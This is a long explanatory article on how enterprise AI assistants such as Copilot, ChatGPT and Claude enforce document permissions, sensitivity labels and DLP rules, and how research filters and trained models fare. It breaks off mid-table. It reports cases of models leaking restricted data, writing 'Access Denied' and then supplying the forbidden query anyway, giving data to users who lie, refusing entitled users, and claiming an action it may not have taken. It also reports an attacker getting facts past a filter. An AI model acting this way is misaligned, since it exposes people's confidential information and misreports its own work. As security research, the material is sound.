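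A company can reproduce part of the protection in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes settings that block chosen SharePoint sites or exclude files with chosen sensitivity labels. The company then has to maintain the same restrictions in both vendors' systems, and a label added in one may be missing from the other.

The results for encrypted files are hard to interpret. Claude decrypted a preview of the file when there was a DLP rule, but did not decrypt the file when there was no rule. A rule to block Copilot should not give Claude more access, so the difference may come from the file, the wording or chance. In a separate test with Excel files already open, the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins summarised content even though the label prohibited extracting it.

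Microsoft does not say how many times it ran each test, and some results clearly varied between attempts. When a site was under Restricted Content Discovery, ChatGPT found a file the user had recently opened only after several prompts that named the file and the site. By the formula for clean tests, a single refusal is compatible with a leak rate as high as 95%. That figure is too pessimistic for an ordinary permission check, which should give the same result every time, but it is a reasonable caution for anything that depends on how the model searches or writes.

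The test questions also named the files. Most oversharing happens when an ordinary request, like Ben's for help with his quarter, brings up a forgotten file, and the test did not cover that case.

Microsoft has an obvious interest in the outcome. The white paper describes the flow of data to other AI tools as "a business risk for Microsoft and its customers". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Takes Aim at ChatGPT* (2026) links Microsoft's more open competition with OpenAI to a "surprisingly small" 15 million paid Copilot seats. The white paper also presents Copilot connectors as the safer alternative without mentioning that they could also hold out-of-date permissions at the time of the test.

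Independent evidence covers only parts of the comparison. *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a test that asked Claude for information about the blog's e-book, whose chapters were on a site under Restricted Content Discovery. Claude found files on other sites but none from that one, which matches Microsoft's result for files the user hadn't opened recently. *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, by ad-cloud-sec, argues that Anthropic's promise to keep users out of other people's private files does not hold for accounts with administrator roles. Such an account may have far more access than its owner uses in daily work, and a connector can inherit that access.

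The products have also changed since May. OpenAI has retired its synced connectors, all three competitors have newer models, and Microsoft has changed how its search handles both kinds of site restriction. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for choosing which assistant to buy.

### What a file name can reveal

Claude's summary for the excluded user probably came from SharePoint's own search. Microsoft acknowledged that this search still listed restricted files for people with direct permission to them. Claude used the details the search returned, while Copilot told the user that the file was not accessible. Microsoft began fixing this search behavior in July, so the same test should now give a different result.

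These details, called metadata, include a file's name, folder, author and date. If the restructuring plan is called "Merger of Sales and Marketing, February redundancies", Ben would learn the main point from the name alone. Even if the name were less informative, he might still learn something if the file is in a folder called "Board" and its author is an employment lawyer. Search results often also include a snippet, a line or two of text around the matching words, which could be the sentence the company wanted to keep from him.

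A list of matching files can also reveal their contents. If the search covers the full text but shows only file names, Ben can search for "merger January", then "merger February" and so on, and see which search returns the merger plan. Twelve searches might be enough to find the month without opening the document. To prevent this, the source system has to remove files Ben isn't allowed to read from the results, not just hide their text.

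Sensitivity labels alone don't solve the problem. Tony Redmond's *Why Copilot Access to “Restricted” Passwords Isn’t as Big an Issue* (2025) notes that a label does not protect a document's metadata, so confidential files can still turn up in Copilot searches. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* similarly warns that a search result can identify a file whose contents ChatGPT can't retrieve or extract.

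With an outside assistant, the vendor receives the metadata too. Chloe may be entitled to see a file named after a company her employer plans to buy, but that company's name now passes through another firm's servers. A Microsoft white paper lists this among the risks of federated connectors, but it also recommends that connectors return only metadata where they don't need the full file, which limits the exposure without removing it.

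### Who may index the company's messages?

On 29 May 2025, Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, announced new limits on how outside apps can store, use and share data they obtain through its APIs. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) applied these limits immediately to new apps and from 30 June to existing ones. According to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), the terms prohibit bulk exports, permanent copies or indexes, and the use of the data in large language models.

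Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) also restricted how fast some apps distributed outside its marketplace could read conversations. New apps and new installations could make only one request a minute, with at most 15 items per request. At that rate, an app could collect 21,600 messages a day and would need about 463 days to copy 10 million. Apps that customers had built for their own use kept their existing limits.

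The change affected Glean, which sells a search tool and assistant that work across a company's systems. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025), a Reuters story, says Glean and others could no longer index or store Slack data long term. Morgan's *Salesforce Rivals Blocked From Using Slack Data* adds that they have to delete messages immediately after using them. In effect, Slack ruled out synced connectors. By October 2025, Slack had begun a limited release of a Real-Time Search API, which lets outside apps search messages when a user asks a question.

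Salesforce says it aims to protect customers' data, and it has a good case. If Ana deletes a message about a colleague's illness, Slack can't remove it from another vendor's index. Slack also can't tell whether that vendor still shows the message to someone who has left the channel. The search interface supports Salesforce's explanation, because it lets competitors use the data without keeping it.

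But Salesforce also sells AI products, and a ban on outside indexes makes competing assistants worse. An assistant that can't keep an index depends on Slack's search quality, rate limits and terms, which Salesforce can change. The messages belong to the customers, many of whom had relied on outside tools to search them. A customer might reasonably accept some risk of stale permissions in exchange for better search.

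Microsoft's position also suits its own interests. Its white paper advises other vendors to search SharePoint live instead of copying it, but according to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot connectors index content from outside systems. If copying SharePoint is dangerous because permissions go out of date, so is copying other systems' content into Microsoft's index. The documentation also warns that a wrong setting, such as granting access to "Everyone", can expose sensitive content.

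A fairer rule would set conditions for any vendor that keeps a copy, including the owner of the source system. The white paper suggests suitable ones, such as rechecking permissions when a user asks a question and promptly deleting cached content when someone loses access. Customers could also choose what to leave out. Glean's *Restrict content via sensitivity labels* describes how to keep SharePoint files with chosen labels out of its index, although customers have to ask Glean's staff to set this up. Such conditions would be harder to enforce than a ban, because Slack would need to verify what happens inside a competitor's index.

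## What do document labels add to permissions?

Glean's customers can exclude SharePoint files by label because a sensitivity label is part of the file. An ACL belongs to the location where the file is stored. If Ana saves a copy of the restructuring plan to another site, the copy gets that site's permissions but keeps its label. Microsoft says the protection a label applies "stays with the content".

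Labels also record how sensitive a file's content is, which ACLs don't, so a company can compare a file's label with its permissions. A file labelled "Highly Confidential" that 2,000 employees can open probably has the wrong label or the wrong permissions, and software can list such files. A label is still only a rough record of intended access, since "Confidential" doesn't specify which people should be able to open the file.

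### Three ways to label the restructuring plan

The plan had no label when Ben asked for help with his quarter. If its author had labelled it, the result would have depended on how the company's administrators had configured that label.

Some labels only mark a document, for example with a footer. With such a label, Copilot still finds and uses the plan, because Ben has permission to open it. Microsoft says that Copilot Chat shows the highest-priority label among an answer's sources, so Ben would see that the information is confidential. That might stop him from forwarding the answer, but he would already know about the merger.

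An administrator can also write a DLP rule that stops Copilot from processing files with the label. Ben's answer then contains nothing from the text of the plan. However, according to Microsoft, the answer can still cite the file. The citation may lead Ben to a file he didn't know existed, and he can follow the link because the rule doesn't change his permissions. The file's name may also give away the merger.

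Finally, a label can encrypt the plan and grant usage rights to chosen people. The VIEW right lets someone read the text and the EXTRACT right lets them copy it. Copilot needs the user to have both. If the label grants them only to Ana and Chloe, Ben can't open the plan anywhere, even though the site's ACL still includes him. If the label gives all staff VIEW without EXTRACT, Ben can read the plan but Copilot won't summarise it for him. Microsoft notes that the default permission level for an encrypting label, "Editor", includes EXTRACT. If an administrator encrypts the plan for all staff at that level, Copilot can still summarise it for Ben.

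These checks add to the ACL rule. Let L(d) be the document's label, B(u) the set of labels that DLP rules block for user u, and R(u, d) the user's rights to the document, with unencrypted documents granting every right. In principle, Copilot may use the text of d for u only if:

ACL(d) ∩ S(u) ≠ ∅, L(d) ∉ B(u) and {VIEW, EXTRACT} ⊆ R(u, d)

Adding conditions can only remove documents from what the assistant may use. A wrong label can therefore hide a document Ben needs or fail to hide the plan, but it can't give him access to the salary table.

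### Reading up and writing down

Military computing had a theory of labels long before office software did. An ACL is a form of discretionary access control, in which whoever controls a document decides who may open it. Under mandatory access control, documents carry labels, people hold clearances, and the system compares the two to decide who may open a document. The document's owner can't override that decision.

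David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the best-known formal version for the US Air Force, starting in 1973, at the research organisation MITRE. In their model, a label has a level, such as Secret, and a set of categories, such as {Nuclear}. A label with level l₁ and categories C₁ dominates one with level l₂ and categories C₂ if:

l₁ ≥ l₂ and C₂ ⊆ C₁

The rule against reading up lets people read a document only if their clearance dominates its label. If Ben's clearance is "Internal" and the plan's label is "Confidential", he can't open it. The model also keeps ordinary access lists, and a reader has to pass both checks, so a careless site setting alone would not have exposed the plan.

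The rule against writing down lets people write only to documents whose labels dominate the level they are working at. It is mainly a defence against software, since it cannot stop a general from repeating a secret aloud. Without the rule, a program running with the general's clearance could copy secret text into an unclassified file without the general noticing. Chloe's assistant does something similar, though not by malicious design, when it puts two colleagues' pay into a draft reply to Ben.

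Applied strictly, the rule would stop Chloe from writing to Ben at all while she has the salary table open. A more flexible approach, which Clark Weissman described in 1969 for a time-sharing system called ADEPT-50, is the high-water mark. The label on a piece of work rises as the program reads more sensitive files, and never falls. For a new document made from sources d₁ to dₙ, the level is:

level(new) = max(level(d₁), …, level(dₙ))

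The new document also gets every category that any of its sources had, so only someone cleared for all the sources can read it. The same rule is the safe one for summaries and cached answers.

### How Copilot passes labels on

Microsoft's version also uses the highest label but has no categories. Administrators give each label a priority number, and a document that Copilot creates from several files gets the label with the highest number.

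This works well if the labels are steps on one scale, such as "Internal", "Confidential" and "Highly Confidential", but less well if they represent departments. Microsoft's training material suggests an "HR Confidential" label that limits performance reviews to HR managers and a "Finance Confidential" label that limits accounting spreadsheets to the finance team. Suppose Chloe can open both kinds of file and asks Copilot for a report based on one of each. If "Finance Confidential" has the higher number, the report gets that label. Anyone in finance with access to the place where Chloe saves the report can then read material from the performance review. Bell and LaPadula's scheme would have required readers to hold both categories.

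Copilot in Word has passed labels on since early 2024, and PowerPoint and Outlook support this too. On 1 July 2026 Microsoft extended label inheritance to files that Copilot generates itself, which previously did not inherit labels automatically. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested this with invented material about an acquisition. After a conversation that Copilot marked "Highly Confidential", Kusenberg asked for a Word report without using the label menu, and the report opened in Word with the same label. Copilot had said in the chat that the report kept its classification, but Kusenberg rightly discounts this, because a language model can write such a sentence whether or not it is true.

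Copilot still doesn't label everything it generates. If it can't apply a label to a file, it notifies the user, who has to classify the file before sharing it. Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026) reports that spoken summaries get the strictest label among their sources when Copilot saves them to OneDrive, but that audio kept only in a Copilot notebook has no label for now.

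Kusenberg calls the method "classification by provenance". The label depends on where the text came from, and no step checks whether the new text is sensitive. If Chloe asks for a meeting agenda and Copilot takes one date from the restructuring plan, the agenda inherits the plan's label. If that label applies encryption, most of the people she invites can't open the agenda.

Repeated inheritance makes this worse. Suppose a share c of a company's documents is confidential, and each new document draws on k of them at random. A new document avoids the confidential label only if all k sources lack it, which has probability (1 − c)ᵏ. If employees then generate documents from those documents, and so on for n rounds, the share that is confidential becomes:

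1 − (1 − c)^(kⁿ)

With c at 5% and five sources each time, the share is 23% after one round, 72% after two and 99.8% after three. The share would rise more slowly in real companies, because confidential sources tend to cluster in the same projects and people keep writing new documents of their own. But it can only rise unless someone lowers a label. As the share rises, the label becomes a poorer guide to what is sensitive, and a DLP rule that blocks the label keeps more harmless material from the assistant.

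Microsoft lets users correct this themselves by replacing an inherited label, or by removing it if the company doesn't make labels compulsory. Chloe can therefore fix her agenda in a few seconds, but she could just as easily remove the label from a sensitive report because she found it inconvenient. Mandatory access control reserves such decisions for specially trusted people or programs, which is safer, but Chloe would have to wait for someone to approve the change to her agenda.

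### Where the rules apply

DLP rules based on labels cover some kinds of content and miss others:

| Content | Does a rule that blocks the label keep its text from Copilot? |
|---|---|
| Files in SharePoint and OneDrive | Yes |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint files kept elsewhere, such as on a laptop | Yes, in those three apps, since mid-2026 |
| Emails | Only those sent on or after 1 January 2025 |
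| Calendar invitations | No |
| Files that a user uploads with a prompt | No |
| Teams chats and meetings | No, because Copilot doesn't recognise their labels |
| Labelled files that Channel Agent, an assistant inside Teams channels, uses | No |
| Content from outside systems, through plugins and connectors | No, because Copilot Chat doesn't recognise its labels |

The second row reflects a recent change. The service that checks labels used to look up each label through the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address, so it couldn't check a file on Chloe's laptop. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that the Office app now passes the label to the service directly. By 17 July, Microsoft (2026) had marked the change as launched, although a June version of its DLP documentation still listed only SharePoint and OneDrive.

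An email's date affects whether a rule covers it. If Chloe discussed an earlier reorganisation with the company's lawyers in 2024, a rule on "Confidential" doesn't cover those messages, even if they all have the label.

Labelling a whole site doesn't fill these gaps, because files don't inherit a site's label. If an administrator labels the site that holds the restructuring plan "Confidential", the plan itself remains unlabelled, and a DLP rule for that label won't apply to it. A change to a rule can also take up to four hours to reach Copilot, and Word, Excel and PowerPoint check the rule only when someone opens a file. If Chloe labels a document while she is working on it, the rule doesn't take effect until she next opens it.

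Another setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, is set on the label itself and stops Office apps from sending the file's content to Microsoft for analysis. In October 2026 Microsoft extended it to all content analysis in Word, Excel and PowerPoint on supported versions, according to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026). The setting also turns off some features that help people protect documents, such as label recommendations and DLP warnings. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, quotes Microsoft's caution that content excluded in the Office apps "remains available" to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat, so an administrator who tests the setting only in Word could easily conclude that it works everywhere.

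Encryption without the EXTRACT right applies in more places, but it also has exceptions. Copilot in the Edge browser can still use encrypted text from the open tab, unless the company has set up DLP in Edge. Copilot Chat can also return text from a file that someone encrypted separately from its label. Double Key Encryption is stricter. The company holds one of the two keys, so Microsoft can't decrypt the file alone, and Copilot can't read it for anyone, including Ana and Chloe.

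All of this applies only to Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. The rival assistants in Microsoft's test read a labelled file despite a rule written for Copilot. Even in Copilot, a software fault can stop a rule from running, as happened in CW1226324.

### Testing a rule

*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, October 2026) is a tutorial in which an administrator builds a DLP rule and then tries to get around it. The test account can open both sample files. The administrator asks Copilot a question before the rule exists, saves the answer as proof that Copilot could use the file, switches the rule on and asks again. The administrator then tries citations, files dragged into the prompt, and apps that enforce the rule differently.

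Bertram lists citations, titles and uploaded files as what still leaks. Microsoft's documentation confirms that blocked files can still appear in citations and that DLP can't scan uploaded files. As for titles, *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) had already noted that labels don't stop Copilot from finding a protected file through its metadata.

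According to *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Information security and compliance, 2026), a blog post on announcements at Microsoft's annual conference, uploaded and linked files will remain unscanned until a preview of file scanning arrives, and most of the announced features will enter preview in January 2027.

Citations are the more serious gap for oversharing, because a citation to the restructuring plan can reach Ben when he only asked for help with his quarter. To upload the plan, he would first have to know about it and open it, at which point he could already read it. Uploads matter more when the company wants to keep a file's text away from the model altogether, for example because a customer contract forbids AI processing.

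Bertram notes that these rules require Microsoft's more expensive E5 licences or an equivalent add-on, so a company with Copilot and only the cheaper E3 licence can't block files by label this way.

### Documents without labels

The largest weakness of labels is that someone or something has to apply them, and Bertram warns that administrators can't write a rule to catch everything unlabelled.

There is little public evidence on what share of a typical company's documents are correctly labelled. In the Australian government's trial, participants described sensitive material that colleagues had not classified properly, but the evaluation gave no rate. Microsoft's recent changes suggest that it expects to find unlabelled files among older documents. When a company sets a default label for a SharePoint library, files already there stay unlabelled until someone edits them. Redmond (2026), in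 *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*, describes a new policy that labels these older Office and PDF files. Each organisation can have only one such policy, which can cover at most ten sites. The restructuring plan is on a site that nobody thinks about, so that site is unlikely to be among the ten.

A default label also gives very little information about any particular file. If the library's default is "General", the policy would give that label to both the restructuring plan and the canteen menu. The company could then report that it had labelled every file in the library, but Ben would still get the same answer.

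Automatic classifiers choose labels for documents based on their content. The simplest search for patterns that Microsoft calls sensitive information types, such as credit card or passport numbers. These work well when the sensitive part has a fixed format. They can miss a restructuring plan, which is mostly ordinary prose, because the sentence that matters might be "the two teams will merge in the second month". The company can add its own patterns, such as a project's code name, but it has to remember to do so for each project. Trainable classifiers learn from examples and can recognise broader kinds of document, but they are more prone to error.

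Even an apparently accurate classifier produces many false alarms when confidential documents are rare. If a share p of documents is confidential, and the classifier catches a share r of those but wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct is:

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose 10,000 of a company's million documents are confidential, and the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 9,000 confidential documents and 49,500 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. It also misses 1,000 confidential documents. If a DLP rule acts on every flag, employees lose access to far more useful material than the company protects. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to about 90%, but the classifier would still miss the same 1,000 documents.

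These rates are invented, and the real ones vary with the type of content. Microsoft is still adjusting its classifiers. Information security and compliance reports that improved versions of the built-in patterns will change which files match a company's rules, and advises administrators to test for unexpected blocks and gaps. The blog also suggests tracking classification quality over time against a target, which would give companies figures that are not publicly available.

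Microsoft plans to rely less on labels in Copilot Cowork, its version of Copilot for long tasks that involve several apps. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Information security and compliance, 2026) reported in November that DLP was expanding to Cowork. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026) describes a further control that would exclude sensitive files and emails from Cowork's answers even if they are unlabeled. Microsoft estimates that the preview and general release will come in January 2027.

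This would help with unlabelled files that contain recognisable data, such as a spreadsheet of bank details. Protection would then depend on Microsoft's software having already classified the file as sensitive, rather than on an employee remembering to label it. If the software hasn't classified the restructuring plan as sensitive, Cowork can still use it for Ben. Microsoft's existing scan of what users type into Copilot doesn't help either, because Ben's question contains nothing sensitive.

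### People who need the blocked files

A rule that keeps the restructuring plan out of Ben's answers may also keep it out of Chloe's, even though she is responsible for the plan. She can still read it, but she loses Copilot's help with some of her most important documents. If this annoys her enough, she may stop labelling her files.

Microsoft's answer is to apply the rule only to selected people. In its example, a company blocks merger documents for everyone except the group working on the merger. For the restructuring plan, the rule would exempt Ana and Chloe. But a company that can name this group has already decided who should have access, so it could restrict the site to the same group. That would protect the plan itself better, since it would also stop Ben from opening it. The rule is still useful for copies, because it applies wherever the label does, including in places nobody has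 checked.

Exemptions are much harder for a label that the whole company uses. Suppose both the restructuring plan and Ben's customer contract are "Confidential". If the rule applies to Ben, the assistant can't tell him when the contract comes up for renewal. If the company exempts him, the assistant can use every "Confidential" file he has permission to open, including the plan. A separate label for restructuring would solve this, but every extra label makes it a little harder for employees to choose the right one.

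Companies can at least explain the block. In November 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) reported that administrators can now add a link to their own guidance to the message users see when a rule stops Copilot from using content. The link would help Chloe find out why Copilot refused, and the citation would show her which file the answer left out and let her open it. Ben would see the same citation, because he also has permission to open the plan and Copilot cannot detect that only Chloe is supposed to.

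## Can a filter, or the model itself, stop what retrieval let through?

If the restructuring plan has no label and its site is open to everyone, none of the checks described so far keeps its text from the language model when Ben asks for help with his quarter. The company can still try to limit what the answer reveals. Software can search the draft answer for forbidden text, trace the draft to its source files, or use a second model to judge whether Ben should receive it. Developers can also train or steer the model to leave out information that Ben's role doesn't permit him to see.

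An ACL check gives the same result every time, but most of these later methods make an estimate, which is sometimes wrong.

### Matching the text

The simplest output filter searches the draft for patterns, such as the format of a bank account number or a project's code name. A more general version compares the draft with the protected documents and removes any long run of words they share.

Liu and colleagues tested this second version on 192 documents, each with three facts for an attacker to recover. Without a filter, the models copied passages of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) on 64% to 89% of the items they were not allowed to quote. A filter that removed any matching eight-token sequence (an 8-gram) cut this copying to zero. But a simulated attacker that could ask three questions, adapting to each reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

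The filter could also easily fail with Ben, who isn't an attacker. Suppose the plan says that "Sales and Marketing will become a single department on 1 February", and the assistant tells Ben not to hire because his team will join another one in the second month of the quarter. The assistant's answer shares no long run of words with the plan, so the filter would not remove it.

Pattern-matching filters also fail when the assistant combines documents. The £5,500 salary that it worked out from two payroll reports appears in neither of them. A rule that blocked every sum of money would catch it, but would also remove the prices from Ben's sales forecast.

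Even a filter that understood the text perfectly would lack some of the information it needs. Suppose the assistant writes, "The Leeds office will close in March." On Monday this appears only in a confidential plan. On Thursday the company announces it to all staff. A filter that receives only the text and Ben's role has to make the same decision on both days, so it will be wrong on one of them. If a share q of the drafts containing that sentence come from an open source and the rest from a forbidden one, the filter's error rate on them is at least:

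min(q, 1 − q)

To do better, it needs to know where the sentence came from.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

As with cached answers and summaries, the safe rule is to give an answer every restriction that applies to anything the model received. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a planner that does this, but acknowledges that the approach may be too restrictive.

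The same paper describes a looser method that first works out which inputs influenced the answer and then generates a new answer from those alone. If the first answer drew only on the sales forecast, the model doesn't receive the salary table the second time, so the new answer can't repeat anything from it.

A document can also influence an answer without leaving any words in it. Suppose the assistant checks the restructuring plan and follows a rule: if the team is about to merge, advise against hiring. Ben receives only "I suggest you don't hire this quarter." *SPA* (2026), a design for AI agents, covers such cases by tracking the information that determined whether a step ran. For a step with inputs x₁ to xₙ, the label is:

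λ(step) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

Here λ(x) is the label of x, pc is the label of whatever information led the program to this step, and ⊔ combines labels so that all their restrictions apply. The advice not to hire gets the plan's label through pc, although it contains no text from the plan. When a result is too sensitive to show in full, SPA removes parts of it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone".

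Software can also estimate influence after the fact. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which records how material moves through an agent's context, tools and memory, then uses a language model to judge what affected the result. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, 92.1% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of those that existed. Its F1 score was 0.93, against 0.52 for FIDES, a system based on labels. The benchmark was built for the same paper, and FIDES may have scored lower for being cautious, which is a smaller fault in a system meant to prevent leaks. NeuroTaint runs offline as an audit, so it can help an investigator but doesn't stop an answer from reaching Ben.

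Tracing would identify the restructuring plan as a source of Ben's answer. The software would then check the plan's ACL, find "Everyone except external users" and release the answer. Tracing is more useful when an earlier check has failed. For example, if the index held an old ACL, the software can check the sources against the current one before displaying the answer. To stop Ben's answer, something has to judge that a salesperson shouldn't learn about the merger yet.

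### Asking a second model

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make that judgment. An administrator describes each role in a few sentences. An input filter identifies which roles might reasonably ask the user's question, and blocks the question if the user's role isn't among them. Otherwise, the software adds the role to the search, the model writes an answer, and a smaller model checks that the retrieved text supports it. Finally, an output filter checks whether the answer suits the role. When a role changes, an administrator can edit its description without training a new model.

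Ben's question would pass the input filter, since any salesperson might ask for help with a quarter. The output filter could catch a mention of the merger, but probably only if his role description specified that sales staff don't hear about reorganisations in advance.

Lorenzo and colleagues had no real company data, so they used 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons as their documents, each tagged with the types of character allowed to use the spell. A wizard could ask about Fireball but not about Cure Wounds. The correct response was to block 261 of the 389 test questions and allow the other 128.

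With its best model, Qwen2.5-14B, ARBITER decided 85% of the questions correctly. It blocked 91% of the forbidden questions, and 87% of the questions it blocked were in fact forbidden (its precision). These figures imply that it let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and blocked about 35 of the 128 permitted ones, or more than a quarter.

A static filter that compared the user's role with the spell's tags let through only about five forbidden questions, but it blocked nearly as many permitted ones. Some of its failures would matter less in a company, because they occurred when the model failed to follow its instructions and answered from what it had learned about a famous game during training. It could not do that with an unpublished restructuring plan. The static filter would therefore probably do better on private documents with correct tags than it did in the experiment. But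 the plan has the wrong tag, so a static filter would let it through every time.

The results also depended heavily on the model. Used alone, the output filter caught 87% of forbidden cases with Qwen2.5-14B but only 44% with DeepSeek-R1. A company can't assume that a filter will keep working after the underlying model changes.

Filters that judge meaning have other weaknesses. Liu and colleagues cite a filter for confidential company information whose recall fell to 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about, and Ben doesn't name one. Another filter they describe blocked attempts to extract data in English, but leakage was 7.5% for questions in Arabic and 17.5% for questions in Swahili, which would matter to a company with offices in several countries.

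### Prompting, checking and fine-tuning

Databases allow a more exact test, because software can determine which tables and columns a query needs. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) added user roles to Spider and BIRD, two collections of questions about databases. Some roles could see everything, some only certain tables or columns, and some almost nothing. The model had to write a query if the role permitted it and refuse otherwise.

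They compared three approaches. In the first, one model received the rules in its prompt and decided for itself. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. In the third, they fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further, on examples of permitted and refused requests from Spider. These are the F1 scores for Mistral-7B, a small model that they tested in all three ways:

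| Approach | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt, without examples | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Separate check by GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Separate check by Mistral-7B itself | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning on Spider | 0.93 | 0.66 |

A separate check helped, but much of the improvement came from using a better model for the check. Fine-tuning worked best on databases like those in the training data and much less well on BIRD, which has more complicated databases and longer rules. A model trained on a company's current permissions could similarly perform worse after a reorganisation.

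In one example, a user could see employees' names and departments but not their salaries. When the user asked for average salaries, the single model wrote the forbidden query, while the separate checker detected the salary column and rejected the request. Small models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then supplied the query anyway.

When GPT-4o-mini was both writer and checker, the reported leakage rate on BIRD rose from 5.5% under short policies to 33% under long ones, which averaged about 22,700 characters.

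Klisura and colleagues also used OrgAccess, a synthetic benchmark of organisational permissions in which a model must grant full access, grant partial access or refuse. The easiest questions involve one permission and the hardest involve five. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested on OrgAccess in 2025, had F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.86 across the three decisions on the easiest questions, but only 0.25 to 0.27 on the hardest. Klisura and colleagues found that a second checking step raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 0.29 to 0.38 on the easiest questions and from 0.20 to 0.25 on the hardest.

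Fine-tuning looked even less effective in a newer benchmark. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested 21,502 combinations of questions and roles across 53 databases and found that fine-tuning and worked examples did little to reduce violations. Some models followed the rules in their reasoning but then wrote a forbidden query, a failure Fei and Yang call a "refusal cliff".

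Fei and Yang recommend leaving enforcement to the database, which can reject a forbidden query regardless of the model's output. A company can't protect a sentence about a merger this way, because the sentence has no columns to restrict. Klisura and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to summaries and reports, where violations are harder to measure.

### Training a model on access rules

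Without special training or instructions, a model may not consider the asker's permissions at all. *EAIR* (2026) tested ten models in 90 simulated office tasks in HR, finance and security. One AI agent passed a request to a specialist agent that could read protected information, but didn't pass on what the requester was allowed to see. The specialist could ask about authorisation, but did so in only six of the 90 tasks, always after reading the protected data, and never asked who the requester was or what they were allowed to receive. The experimenters deliberately set up a weak system, in which they told the specialist to trust its colleague and aim for completeness. The result therefore shows that models often fail to make up for a missing permission check, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary systems leak.

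Training can improve how well a model withholds restricted data. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which a model answers questions about an invented company's employees. Under the benchmark's rules, only the employee, their supervisor and HR may receive an employee's data. None of the models tested followed these rules consistently. In *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 31,000 correct responses and tested it on 10,500 new questions.

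After the training, the model's share of correct responses rose from 55% to 77%. It rose from 15% to 57% on malicious requests for other people's data, and from 1% to 34% on a harder set in which users lied to obtain data, so the model still failed on about two-thirds of that set. The model also became slightly worse at answering supervisors who were entitled to the information, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a test of general reasoning, fell from 77% to 68%. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, got 75% right without this training, but only 2% on the questions involving lies.

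The lies matter because the model decides from text alone. If Ben writes that he is standing in for Ana this week, the model may treat that as true and give him the salary table. An ordinary ACL check ignores such claims and uses the account he signed in with.

Training a model both to answer questions and to enforce permissions may also make it too strict. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) found that models trained to do both were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at access decisions than models trained only to classify requests. Much of the difference came from the dual-purpose models refusing people who should have had access.

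Fazlija and colleagues also prove that some inference is impossible to prevent while related facts remain visible. They measure how much better than chance someone can guess a private fact. With G equally likely options and a probability P of guessing correctly, the advantage is:

(P − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G)

Suppose a company has ten pay bands, and knowing someone's job title lets Ben guess the right band 60% of the time. His advantage over random guessing is (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.56, before he asks the assistant anything. A model that never mentions pay can't reduce that advantage. Fei and Yang give a more direct example, in which someone is allowed to see hourly wages and hours worked but not salaries, and can calculate the salaries by multiplying the two.

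### Steering the model's internal state

In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to control what a model says by changing its hidden states as it writes. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text so far at a given layer, and in Qwen2.5-7B it has 3,584 numbers. The researchers gave the model the same questions with and without a description of the user's permissions, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. Just 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these differences.

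PERMIT therefore changes only a small part of the hidden state. If h is the original state, the adjusted state is:

h′ = h + α Rᵀ(ψₖ(Rh) − Rh)

The matrix R picks out the directions related to permissions. The function ψₖ, which developers train separately for each set of permissions k, adjusts the state along those directions, and Rᵀ converts the adjustment back to the full list. α controls the strength of the adjustment, and a value of about 0.5 gave the best balance because stronger steering also suppressed information the user was allowed to have.

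Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on records from a medical management system, covering four roles with four permission levels each. The model received a whole record and had to reveal only the fields that the user's level allowed. The table shows the share of responses that leaked restricted information and the F1 score for giving the permitted facts:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leaks | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: leaks | Qwen2.5-7B: F1 |
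|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
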